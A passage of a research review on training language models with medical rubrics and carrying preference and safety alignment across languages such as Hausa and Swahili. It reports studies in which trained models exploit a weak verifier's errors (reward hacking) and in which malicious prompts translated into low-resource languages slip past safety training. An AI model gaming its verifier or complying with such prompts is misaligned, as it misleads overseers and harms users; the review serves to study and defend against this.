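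The researchers used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model with each kind of rubric. The table shows the model's percentage scores on HealthBench Hard, the full HealthBench, and the safety and ethics part of LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Drafted rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
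| Physician-revised rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The unrevised drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points in the rise from 5.2% to 22.9%. The physicians' edits added 1.7 points on the hard questions and 4.1 on the whole test, and the safety score was lower with them than without. Differences this small could be due to chance. The drafts also depended on physicians, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer they had preferred when it wrote the criteria. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for using rubrics than for having physicians revise each one.

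The comparison with more questions is encouraging for projects with little money because the extra rubrics needed no new physician time. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computation, training on a wider range of questions helped more than repeated training on the same ones. Scores rose as the number of distinct questions increased from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains below 5,000.

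A larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rose from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. This was higher than DeepSeek-R1 (15.1%) and OpenAI's o3 (31.6%), but slightly lower than Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size. These comparisons are already dated. Ye and colleagues list GPT-5 at 46.2% and report 50.0% for their own 32-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 4,000 other HealthBench conversations and the accompanying rubrics. GPT-5 is now several releases old. ClinAlign's result is therefore best read as a measure of how much rubric training can improve a given model.

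### How much expert time the alternatives need

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reuses rubrics that physicians had already written. The researchers took HealthBench criteria on tasks involving health data, grouped those with similar meanings and condensed them into 29 general criteria. For example, warnings not to invent a laboratory result and not to alter a patient's symptoms both become a requirement to stay faithful to the evidence. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments, a tenth of the total, with a kappa of 0.9.

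For each new question, a model selects the criteria that apply. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.5% on held-out health-data tasks with selected criteria and 5.1% with all 29 at once. Yang and colleagues report that training on the selected criteria worked nearly as well as training on the physicians' own rubrics, and that the advantage over simpler rubrics carried over to a translated Chinese test. The small amount of new expert time somewhat understates the work required, because the method depends on the many physicians who wrote HealthBench. A field without a similar collection would need experts to write one first.

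In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of physicians to write rubrics. They asked three models from different companies to propose 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and kept only those that all three had proposed. Experts were involved only in a check on 17 questions, in which two of them judged 99.3% of the resulting criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of criteria from a single model. Requiring agreement can still let through an error that the models share, and it discards any good criterion that only one of them proposed.

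Zhu and colleagues also changed the scoring. Their verifier gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and the reward is the average of these scores minus a penalty for excessive length. A yes-or-no verifier would give the same score to an answer that omits the metformin threshold and one that states it wrongly. Different answers can still tie under the new scale, because two correct points and one error average the same as one correct point and two omissions. When all eight answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the judge compares them in pairs using a separate prompt. A comparison counts only if the judge picks the same answer when the order of the two is reversed.

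On HealthBench Hard, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 23.6% to 26.0% with rubrics from one model and 32.7% with the agreed rubrics. Giving errors lower scores than omissions raised this to 36.4%, and breaking ties raised it to 39.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. For example, the agreed rubrics cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 87% to 45%, and tie-breaking brought it back to 75%. The tie-breaker changed the training signal for only 90 groups of answers, about 0.6% of the total, which is probably too few to explain a 30-point gain.

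*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinMPO, a method in which experts define good reasoning once, in a rubric. Five psychiatrists wrote the rubric, which awards up to 2 points for each of five clinical steps, such as identifying symptoms and planning treatment, and adds or subtracts 1 point for clarity and 1 for organisation. The researchers trained a reward model to apply the rubric, using 18,569 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-5 had generated from 4,474 psychiatry articles. The psychiatrists also reviewed a random 30% of a separate collection of exam questions.

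To validate the reward model, three clinicians compared 521 pairs of answers. Where both the clinicians and the reward model had a preference, they agreed on clarity in all 152 cases and on organisation in 97.2%. Agreement was lowest on clinical accuracy, the quality that matters most, at 71.7%. The scoring reduces this problem by giving most of its points to clinical steps, but training could still improve a model's style more easily than its clinical accuracy.

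| Study | Expert work for training | Other sources of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues (ClinAlign) | 632 hours of labelling and revision, plus refinement of 119 principles | Drafts by GPT-5.1 |
| Yang and colleagues (Health-SCORE) | A check of 500 assignments by two experts | Existing HealthBench rubrics by physicians |
| Zhu and colleagues (ConRub-Med) | None on the training rubrics, apart from a check on 17 questions | Agreement between three models |
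| Lin and colleagues (ClinMPO) | One rubric by five psychiatrists, and review of samples of the questions | Articles and questions processed by GPT-5 |

The studies are easier to rank by how much expert time they used than by their results, because they used different models and tests. ClinMPO is especially hard to compare because its main test measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 28.3% to 32.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Senior medical students averaged 30.9%.

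These scores are low because the test kept only questions that fewer than nine of thirteen models had answered correctly. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model was one of the thirteen, so the selection lowered its score and probably exaggerated its later improvement. There was almost no correlation between the questions a model answered correctly before training and those it answered correctly afterwards. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that training reorganised the model's answers, but it would also be consistent with frequent guessing on very hard questions. On medical questions outside psychiatry, the larger model's gains were under 1 point.

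The clinicians' blind comparison is stronger evidence. They found that the 8-billion-parameter model made fewer clinical errors after training in 48.9% of the 521 cases and more in 22.3%. Its explanations were clearer in 63.9% of cases. On average, the clinicians thought the model reasoned better after training.

### A verifier that gives too much credit

ClinAlign, Health-SCORE and ConRub-Med all use a language model as the verifier, and its mistakes can reward the wrong behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a model exploits such mistakes, a form of reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but took no part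 in the training.

Before training, the weak verifier, a cheaper model, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92.1%. The weak verifier's mistakes mattered much more once training began.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The true shares are probably higher, because credit counted as wrong only if the panel rejected it unanimously. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak verifier.

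On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended. The weak verifier's reward kept rising even as its model's HealthBench score fell, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

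The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, an answer that asked only about a child's age was credited with also asking whether the child was drinking. In the second, verifiers treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. In the third, they accepted answers that raised the right topic without making the right claim, such as mentioning malaria but not advising a test. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about seven times less often. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements, as ConRub-Med does, should remove some mistakes of the first kind.

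Developers who cannot afford a panel can use another warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. With a weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving.

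This is a concern for the other medical experiments, since ClinAlign and ConRub-Med both used Qwen3-32B as the verifier. In ClinAlign's own check, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of criteria, compared with 76.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but it still differed on about one in eight. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored its own answers at 28.8% on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-4.1 scored them at 14.7%. Both projects report final HealthBench scores from GPT-4.1, so exploiting errors that only Qwen makes should not inflate the results, though exploiting errors that both models make still could.

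Ye and colleagues used the model under training as its own verifier. Its agreement with physicians' marks did not deteriorate, although a model that grades itself might be expected to become more lenient. This is the model that reached 50.0% under GPT-4.1. Using the same model for both jobs also cut the time per training step by up to 30%.

### A rubric that omits the faults

An incomplete rubric would still be a problem even with a perfect verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare answers from the model before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they did not.

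On a seven-point rating scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The stronger verifier did help, since overall quality fell by about 1 point, compared with more than 2 points in the run with the weak one.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding something or being correct beyond the listed points. For example, if a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria that each require a fact, an answer that meets five scores 0.5. Adding three paragraphs that meet two more criteria but also contain a false claim about a drug raises the score to 0.7, because no criterion covers that claim. The trained models did write longer answers with more incorrect claims, although the researchers note that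 this association does not prove the cause.

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Physicians find this hard too, though less so, and about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for things an answer should include. The panel also preferred the untrained model when it judged answers to HealthBench questions without the rubric.

Automated judges usually prefer long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones here is hard to dismiss as a known bias, although the language models on the panel may undervalue thoroughness in medical advice. The experiment's more serious limitations are its older, small model, single run per condition and rubrics with no negative weights. ClinAlign and ConRub-Med may have done less damage. Zhu and colleagues subtract points for errors and report that their final model wrote the shortest answers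 of the versions they compared. Yang and colleagues also found no increase in length but warn that a model could still learn stock phrases and needless disclaimers.

Other results suggest that rubric gains should be interpreted cautiously. As Ye and colleagues' model wrote longer answers, its completeness scores rose but its communication became less clear. ConRub-Med, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 39.0% on HealthBench Hard, compared with 37.7% for GPT-5 Mini. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions, it scored 17.0%, compared with 45.1% for GPT-5 Mini. Training had raised ConRub-Med's HealthBench Hard score by almost 33 points but its MedXpertQA score by less than half a point.

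Training a model to include questions about kidney function, or advice to take a sick baby to a doctor, makes its answers more useful even if the training adds no medical knowledge. But its rubric score rises mainly because its answers include more of the content the rubric lists. To find out whether the answers are better overall, clinicians would need to compare them with the model's answers from before the training, without seeing the rubric, and count the false statements in both.

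## Training experiments that carry preferences across languages

Few projects could find enough Hausa-reading clinicians to repeat an experiment such as ClinAlign. It would be much cheaper to collect preferences in English and train a model to apply them in other languages.

A single preference between English answers can reflect medical content, style and local advice. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and American raters prefer the answer that asks the child's age, uses headings and recommends calling the paediatrician's night line. Asking the child's age matters just as much in Hausa, but Hausa readers may or may not like the headings, and a parent in Kano needs to hear about a malaria test instead of the night line. If a model trained on such preferences wins more comparisons in Hausa, the win rate alone does not show which of these it learned.

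### Translated preferences

The most direct approach is to translate English training data. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, began by sending translated malicious prompts to GPT-4. In Hausa, 32% of its relevant answers were harmful, compared with at most 2% in each of nine high-resource languages.

They then machine-translated a collection of English safety data and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, including Hausa. The table shows the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful.

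| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from translated preferences | 66.0 | 78.0 |

Fine-tuning helped high-resource languages about twice as much as low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model then undid part of the improvement in high-resource languages and most of it in low-resource ones. Because this preference stage did harm even in high-resource languages, the experiment is weak evidence about whether preferences transfer. The low-resource figures are also less certain, because only 23.6% of the answers in those languages were relevant after reinforcement learning.

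Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of text in low-resource languages in the model's original training. This is plausible, but the translated training data was probably also worse in those languages, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, had more success with a model already trained in its target languages. Aya 23 8B had general training and fine-tuning in 23 languages, though not Hausa. For each translated prompt, one model wrote an answer directly in the target language, and a less multilingual model wrote one in English, which a program then translated. A reward model chose the better answer, rejecting the translated one 91% of the time. The pairs therefore mostly trained Aya to avoid text that reads like a translation.

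The researchers compared DPO with a reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO, which scores each sampled answer against the average of the others. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models against the original Aya. The table shows win and loss percentages averaged over 23 languages; the rest were ties.

| Training prompts | DPO, wins / losses | RLOO, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
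| 50,000 in five languages | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

The best result came from training on only five languages. That model won 54.4% of its comparisons with the original Aya, which won 35.8%, a difference of 18.6 points.

English preferences alone carried over a little to other languages. With RLOO, the model trained only on English led by 7.3 points in the other 22 languages. A model trained on the same number of prompts, spread over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, led by 19.4 points in the remaining 18. A project with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect preferences in a few varied languages than only in English. But the model had already been trained on those 18 languages before the preference stage, so the result is weak evidence for languages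 it has seen little of.

Some of the lead may also reflect preferences that the reward model shares with GPT-4 Turbo, since their rankings matched 87.3% of the time. In the largest RLOO run, answers got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect the model had begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

### English judgements as the standard

Another approach uses a model's English training to label its own answers in other languages. A model trained with DPO can score answers without a separate reward model, by how much training has changed their probability. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, applied this to a version of Llama 3 that had learned preferences only from English data. Their method has four steps:

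1. Translate 3,000 English prompts into each target language.
2. Have the model write ten answers to each translated prompt.
3. Score each answer as a reply to the original English prompt, with an added instruction to answer in the target language.
4. Take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair, train on the pairs with DPO, and repeat.

The score in the third step is:

$$R = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

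Here x_en is the English prompt with the added instruction, y is the answer in the other language, π is the English-trained model and π_ref is the model it was trained from. The last term penalises length. If English preference training tripled the probability of one Spanish answer and halved that of another, the first scores higher unless it is much longer.

With the prompt kept in English, the scores agreed with GPT-4o's choices 65% of the time on average, across 100 pairs in each of Spanish, Russian, German and French. Agreement fell to 56% with the prompt in the target language, and to 47%, no better than guessing, when the model translated the answers into English before scoring them. A separate reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena reached 62%. The method therefore provides a usable but noisy signal without new labels.

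After two rounds of training, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in English and these four languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Adjusted for answer length, it rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from longer answers. English improved by a similar amount, which suggests that part of the gain was general improvement.

In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the unadjusted win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The method can only choose among ten answers that the model itself writes, so it helps little when all ten are poor.

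English can also set a target for how strongly a model should prefer one answer to another. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, applied this idea to safety. They measure the gap between a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u to the same prompt as:

$$G = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log \pi(y_u\mid x)$$

Dividing by length makes short refusals comparable with long harmful answers. For Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English but 0.05 in Swahili, and malicious prompts succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

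MPO trains the model to bring the gap for each translated pair close to the gap for the English original:

$$L = \left(\beta\,G_{\text{target}} - G_{\text{English}}\right)^2 + \text{a penalty for changing the model's English representations}$$

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap. If β is 1, the English gap is 1.58 and the Swahili gap is 0.05, the first term is about 2.3. It falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.58 and rises again if the gap grows further. DPO has no such stopping point because a wider margin always lowers its loss, so it keeps pushing the model to fit the translated pairs even when they are faulty.

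The researchers used just 100 pairs, translated into six languages. They measured how often Llama 3.1 failed to refuse prompts from MultiJail, a set of malicious prompts in several languages.

| Training | Average of six languages | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

DPO barely reduced failures in Swahili, while MPO cut them by more than two-thirds. Incoherent answers did not count as refusals, and scores on general tests hardly changed, so the model had not stopped understanding or begun to refuse everything. Gemma 2, which was safer to begin with, improved less, with its failure rate falling from 11.0% to 6.8%.

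When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one, the average failure rate rose to 58.2%, higher than with no training. The usual drift penalty also ruined the result, apparently because it stopped the other languages from changing enough. Penalising changes to English representations instead preserved the model's English while leaving the other languages free to change.

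MPO assumes that the English judgement is right for everyone. Zhao and colleagues defend this by describing safety guidelines as universal principles, citing the user policies of OpenAI and Meta. The assumption is reasonable for requests for help building a bomb, but harder to defend for advice on medicines, since a drug that is safe to buy in one country may often be counterfeit in another.

### The language of the answer

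A model trained mostly on English may answer a Korean question in English. Ordinary preference pairs do not teach it otherwise if both answers are in Korean. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, therefore rank four answers to each prompt in this order:

1. the good answer in the user's language
2. the good answer in English
3. the bad answer in the user's language
4. the bad answer in English

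The order puts quality before language, so for the parent in Kano, accurate advice in English would rank above dangerous advice in Hausa. This seems right even for someone who needs help to read English.

The method sums a DPO-style loss over the six pairs that four answers make. It gives more weight to pairs whose answers differ more in value and are closer in the model's current ranking. Suppose the four answers have values of 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the model already ranks them correctly. Under the paper's main weighting formula, about a third of the total weight falls on the pair of good answers, which differ only in language. A separate term directly raises the probability of the best answer, which should help prevent likelihood displacement. On held-out pairs, the preferred answers did become more probable, whereas ordinary DPO left their probability largely unchanged.

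Lee and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 English prompts and their translations, holding back a tenth for testing. The table shows how often each preference-trained model beat a version that had only supervised fine-tuning, adjusted for length. A score below 50% means preference training made the answers worse.

| Starting model | Method | Indonesian | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
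| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 57.9% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ranking | 63.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 59.2% | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ranking | 68.0% | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 56.0% | 28.0% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Ranking | 66.8% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

Ordinary DPO made every model worse in Swahili and Bengali. Ranking always did better than DPO, but Llama 3 was the only model for which it clearly beat fine-tuning alone in those languages. A community that has a weak model for its language could reasonably stop at fine-tuning.

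The judge, a version of GPT-5, also marked down answers in the wrong language, so some of the gain may come from answering in the right language rather than from better advice. When the researchers gave all six pairs equal weight, the model drifted back towards English and its win rates fell. The improvement in content appears smaller on knowledge tests. With Llama 3, accuracy on a translated exam was 4.3 points higher with ranking than with DPO in Indonesian, but only 1.0 point higher in Swahili.

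English may not be the best language to learn from. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* gives the example of a Japanese question about which city has Ferragamo's main shop. The model answered Rome in Japanese and English, but correctly answered Florence in French. The paper's method, LRPO, is designed to find and reward such answers during training.

LRPO treats the choice of language as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. The program first classifies each question by topic and, where relevant, by region. It keeps a score for every language under each topic and region, and chooses language ℓ with probability:

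$$p(\ell\mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{A_{\text{topic},\ell}+B_{\text{region},\ell}}{\tau}\right)$$

A and B are the topic and region scores. A higher τ spreads the choices across more languages instead of concentrating them on the highest-scoring ones. The model writes some of its answers in the language of the question and the rest in languages chosen this way. Each answer's reward is based on its similarity to a reference answer, or is zero if the answer is in the wrong language. GRPO then updates the model, and the program moves each language's score towards the average reward for answers in that language. During training, the language choices for questions about China shifted towards Chinese, and those for questions about France shifted towards related languages such as Spanish.

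The training data came from native speakers of 14 languages, so LRPO did not depend on English preferences. On five tests, a small Qwen model averaged 28.6 points before training, 30.4 with ordinary GRPO and 32.2 with LRPO. Mathematics improved most, from 24.9 before training to 32.3 with GRPO and 38.3 with LRPO.

Writing training answers in several languages may help, but using the bandit to choose the languages adaptively seems to add little. A fixed rule that assigned three-quarters of the answers to English averaged 31.9, only 0.3 points less than the bandit. LRPO also benefited from a preliminary round of fine-tuning that taught the model to answer in a requested language. Without it, LRPO averaged 30.44, compared with 30.42 for GRPO. With Llama and Gemma models, LRPO beat GRPO by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

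In the same experiments, MPO left the Qwen model at 28.4 points on these general tasks, slightly below its score before training. Copying English preferences can therefore work well for refusals without improving knowledge or mathematics.

### Adapting with 100 pairs

A small language community might manage to collect 100 preference pairs of its own. Training on so few usually achieves little, but the result also depends on where training starts. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, use other languages to find a starting point from which a model can adapt quickly. Their objective is:

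$$L_M(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L\left(\omega - \alpha\nabla L(\omega;\tau);\tau\right)\right]$$

ω is the model's parameters, τ is now a language, L is the preference loss in that language and α is the size of a training step. The bracketed expression is the loss after one training step on language τ. The objective averages this loss over languages, so it favours parameters that improve quickly rather than ones that are already good.

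Suppose one starting point has losses of 0.50 in Italian and 0.60 in Catalan, and one training step in each language lowers them to 0.45 and 0.55. A second has losses of 0.65 in both languages, but one step in each lowers them to 0.35 and 0.40. Ordinary joint training would favor the first because its average loss is lower before the step, while meta-learning favors the second because it has the lower average afterward.

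In each round, the program picks some languages, takes a trial step in each and measures the loss on fresh pairs. It then moves the shared starting point in the direction that would have reduced those losses. After the last round, ordinary DPO adapts the model to the target language. In another version, the researchers meta-train a reward model the same way.

The paper proves that the algorithm's expected distance from the best starting point is at most 2ασ/m. In this bound, σ measures how much the languages' training directions differ, and m how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. The guarantee requires several assumptions:

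- The reward, or the logarithm of an answer's probability apart from a normalising term, is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer.
- The pairs in every language vary enough to determine the weight of every feature.
- The training directions in different languages do not differ too much.
- For DPO, the starting model does not find either answer in a pair vastly more probable than the other, and the trial step is small.

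Training a real language model changes its features as well as their weights, so the proof does not apply directly to the models in the experiments. The second assumption is also least likely to hold where data is scarce. If every Hausa pair concerned greetings, for example, the pairs could not be used to determine how much weight to give a dose. Even where the assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the starting point found by the algorithm and does not guarantee that the adapted model will give good answers.

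Lin and colleagues report that their approach raises win rates by up to 33.4% with 100 pairs. The table shows some of the DPO results, measured against the untrained model. In each case, the joint training and meta-learning used other languages, all of them Romance.

| Model | Target language | DPO alone | After joint training | After meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Indonesian | 49.0% | 63.6% | 76.9% |
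| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Kannada | 59.3% | 57.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | French | 53.8% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | French | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | Romanian | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |

Meta-learning produced its largest gains on a tiny model. On BLOOM, it beat DPO alone by only about 5 to 8 points, and joint training by less. With 40,000 preference pairs in the target language, joint training beat meta-learning on BLOOM in all three languages tested. Meta-learning therefore looks most useful for the small preference datasets it was designed for.

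The languages used for meta-training may not need to resemble the target language. When French was the target, the researchers found no clear difference between meta-training on Romance languages and meta-training on two mixed groups that included Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. This is encouraging for Hausa, which has few related languages with plentiful data.

However, the scarcity in these experiments was artificial. The judge was a reward model trained on the target language's full set of preference pairs, which numbered more than 40,000 in the main dataset, Okapi. A community with only 100 pairs could not build such a judge. Dang and colleagues add that Okapi's creators had ChatGPT rank the answers after translating them back into English. The judge may therefore have learned little about what speakers of Kannada or Indonesian like.

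### Content, style and local norms

Transfer looks strongest for the simplest kind of content, the decision to refuse. MPO changed that decision in Swahili with 100 translated pairs, probably because Llama 3.1 already refused the right requests in English. Advising on a child's fever in Hausa requires more, because the model has to ask the right questions, get the doses right and write clearly. None of these experiments trained on medical preferences.

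Much of the evidence on open-ended answers could reflect style. Dang and colleagues mostly rewarded text that did not read like a translation, Yang and colleagues obtained longer answers, and the ranking method rewarded answering in the right language. Natural wording and the right language help readers, but a model can improve in both without giving safer advice.

Automated judges, which are less reliable in low-resource languages, scored all the open-ended comparisons. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so a judge that is weak in Swahili could hide a real improvement. Such mistakes are unlikely to produce a win rate as low as Mistral's 24.6% in Bengali after DPO, which suggests that the training made its Bengali answers worse.

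The tests are even weaker evidence about local norms. Most prompts were translated from English, and Dang and colleagues used a set whose creators had avoided cultural and geographic references. This makes languages easier to compare, but it removes questions that should be answered differently in Kano and Chicago. LRPO is a partial exception, because its tests included questions that native speakers wrote about local knowledge. After training, the Qwen model still answered only 8.7% of these correctly, up from 6.0%.

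In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) conclude that translated English benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. Such benchmarks contain only the dangers that their English authors thought of. Translation can still help detect toxicity, since an insult can remain recognisable in another language. The review cites work in which translating text into English before checking it for toxicity beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

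The review describes a 2025 test by Inuwa-Dutse in which a language model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. MPO could correct this only if the model already preferred the safe answer to the same question in English. Someone would also have to write a preference pair about the products, and raters who have never seen them have no reason to.

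## Training experiments with data corrected or written by speakers

How much speakers can improve training data depends largely on when they join a project. A Hausa speaker who recognises toxic products, for example, can correct only data that mentions them. Speakers can edit preference pairs machine-translated from English, or they can write the prompts and judge the answers themselves. Developers can also turn old edits into preference pairs by treating each corrected translation as better than the raw one.

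### Three uses of a speaker's time

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) started from translated pairs. People corrected 3,000 of the examples in their dataset, HausaSafeLM, and the other 7,000 are unedited Google Translate output.

*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) needed no new annotation because translators often correct machine output and some of their corrections are public. The prompt is a request to translate an English sentence, the corrected translation is the chosen answer, and the uncorrected machine translation is the rejected answer. In one German pair, the machine translation left the word "turncoat" in English and the translator replaced it with *Verräter*. In another German example in the paper, the two versions are identical, so the pair contains no preference.

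CAPO, short for confidence-aware preference optimization, also changes the DPO loss. It drops the frozen reference model and adds a ratio:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\log\pi(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

In the formula Pokharel and colleagues print, the ratio of the corrected version's log-probability to the raw one's shrinks when the model gives the corrected version a clearly higher probability, because log-probabilities are negative. They intend it to grow. If the corrected version has a log-probability of −20 and the raw one −40, the ratio is 0.5, and swapping them makes it 2. With the paper's settings (β = 0.1, α = 2), the formula also rewards making the corrected version less probable whenever the raw one's log-probability is above −20, as it might be for a short, easy sentence.

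The trained model still improved, so perhaps most pairs were past that point or the code differs from the formula. Its average conversation score across seven languages rose from 7.03 to 7.40 out of 10, while ordinary DPO on the same 800 pairs reached 7.09. Because both methods used the same data, this comparison tests the loss, not the value of corrections. Most of the seven languages also have plenty of text available.

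Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *INDOPREF*, collected Indonesian preference data from native speakers. Fluent speakers wrote 522 prompts or adapted them from local sources. Five language models answered each prompt, producing 2,610 answers. Two groups of native speakers scored every answer for relevance and fluency, giving more than 10,000 scores.

| Source | Size | Work by speakers | Agreement |
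|---|---|---|---|
| Lemofouet and colleagues (HausaSafeLM) | 3,000 corrected and 7,000 uncorrected examples | Four rounds of editing on the 3,000; hours and cost not reported | Not reported |
| Pokharel and colleagues (CAPO) | 800 training pairs, 100 for each of eight target languages | None new | Not measured, since the corrected version always counts as better |
| Wiyono and colleagues (IndoPref) | 522 prompts, 4,099 pairs | Writing prompts and scoring 2,610 answers twice | 0.965 for relevance, 0.862 for fluency |

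IndoPref's agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. They are much higher than the kappa of 0.47 among ClinAlign's physicians. This may be partly because alpha rises when answers differ widely in quality, and IndoPref's answers came from five models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. The figures also describe scores for single answers, which may be easier to agree on than a choice between two good ones.

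Wiyono and colleagues used the IndoPref pairs to test automated judges, the best of which picked the preferred answer 74.3% of the time. They did not train a model on the pairs, so IndoPref shows that speakers can produce consistent native data, but not how much training on that data would improve a model.

### How the Hausa dataset was made

HausaSafeLM comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of about 70,000 prompts, each with two answers labelled for safety. The researchers dropped four of its 19 harm categories (copyright, privacy violation, white-collar crime and animal abuse) because they considered them Western concerns or unimportant in the Hausa setting. They do not report consulting Hausa speakers about this choice. Omitting privacy is questionable for any chatbot that gives medical advice, since someone in Kano might well ask how to find out a neighbour's HIV status.

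They grouped the other 15 categories under six headings, such as violence and public health, and machine-translated every prompt and answer. Editors then went over the 3,000 examples four times:

- for fluency, correcting the grammar and making the Hausa idiomatic
- for meaning, restoring harmful content that the translation program had softened and checking that the chosen answer really was a refusal
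- for register, adjusting how formal the text was
- for setting, replacing Western organisations and scenarios with local ones

The meaning pass matters most for preference training. If translation turns a dangerous answer into a vague one, the model can no longer learn from the pair what to avoid. The pass for setting can move an English scenario to Kano but cannot add local dangers that the English data lacks. Even the test set still contained a request for advice on stealing candles from Bath & Body Works, an American shop.

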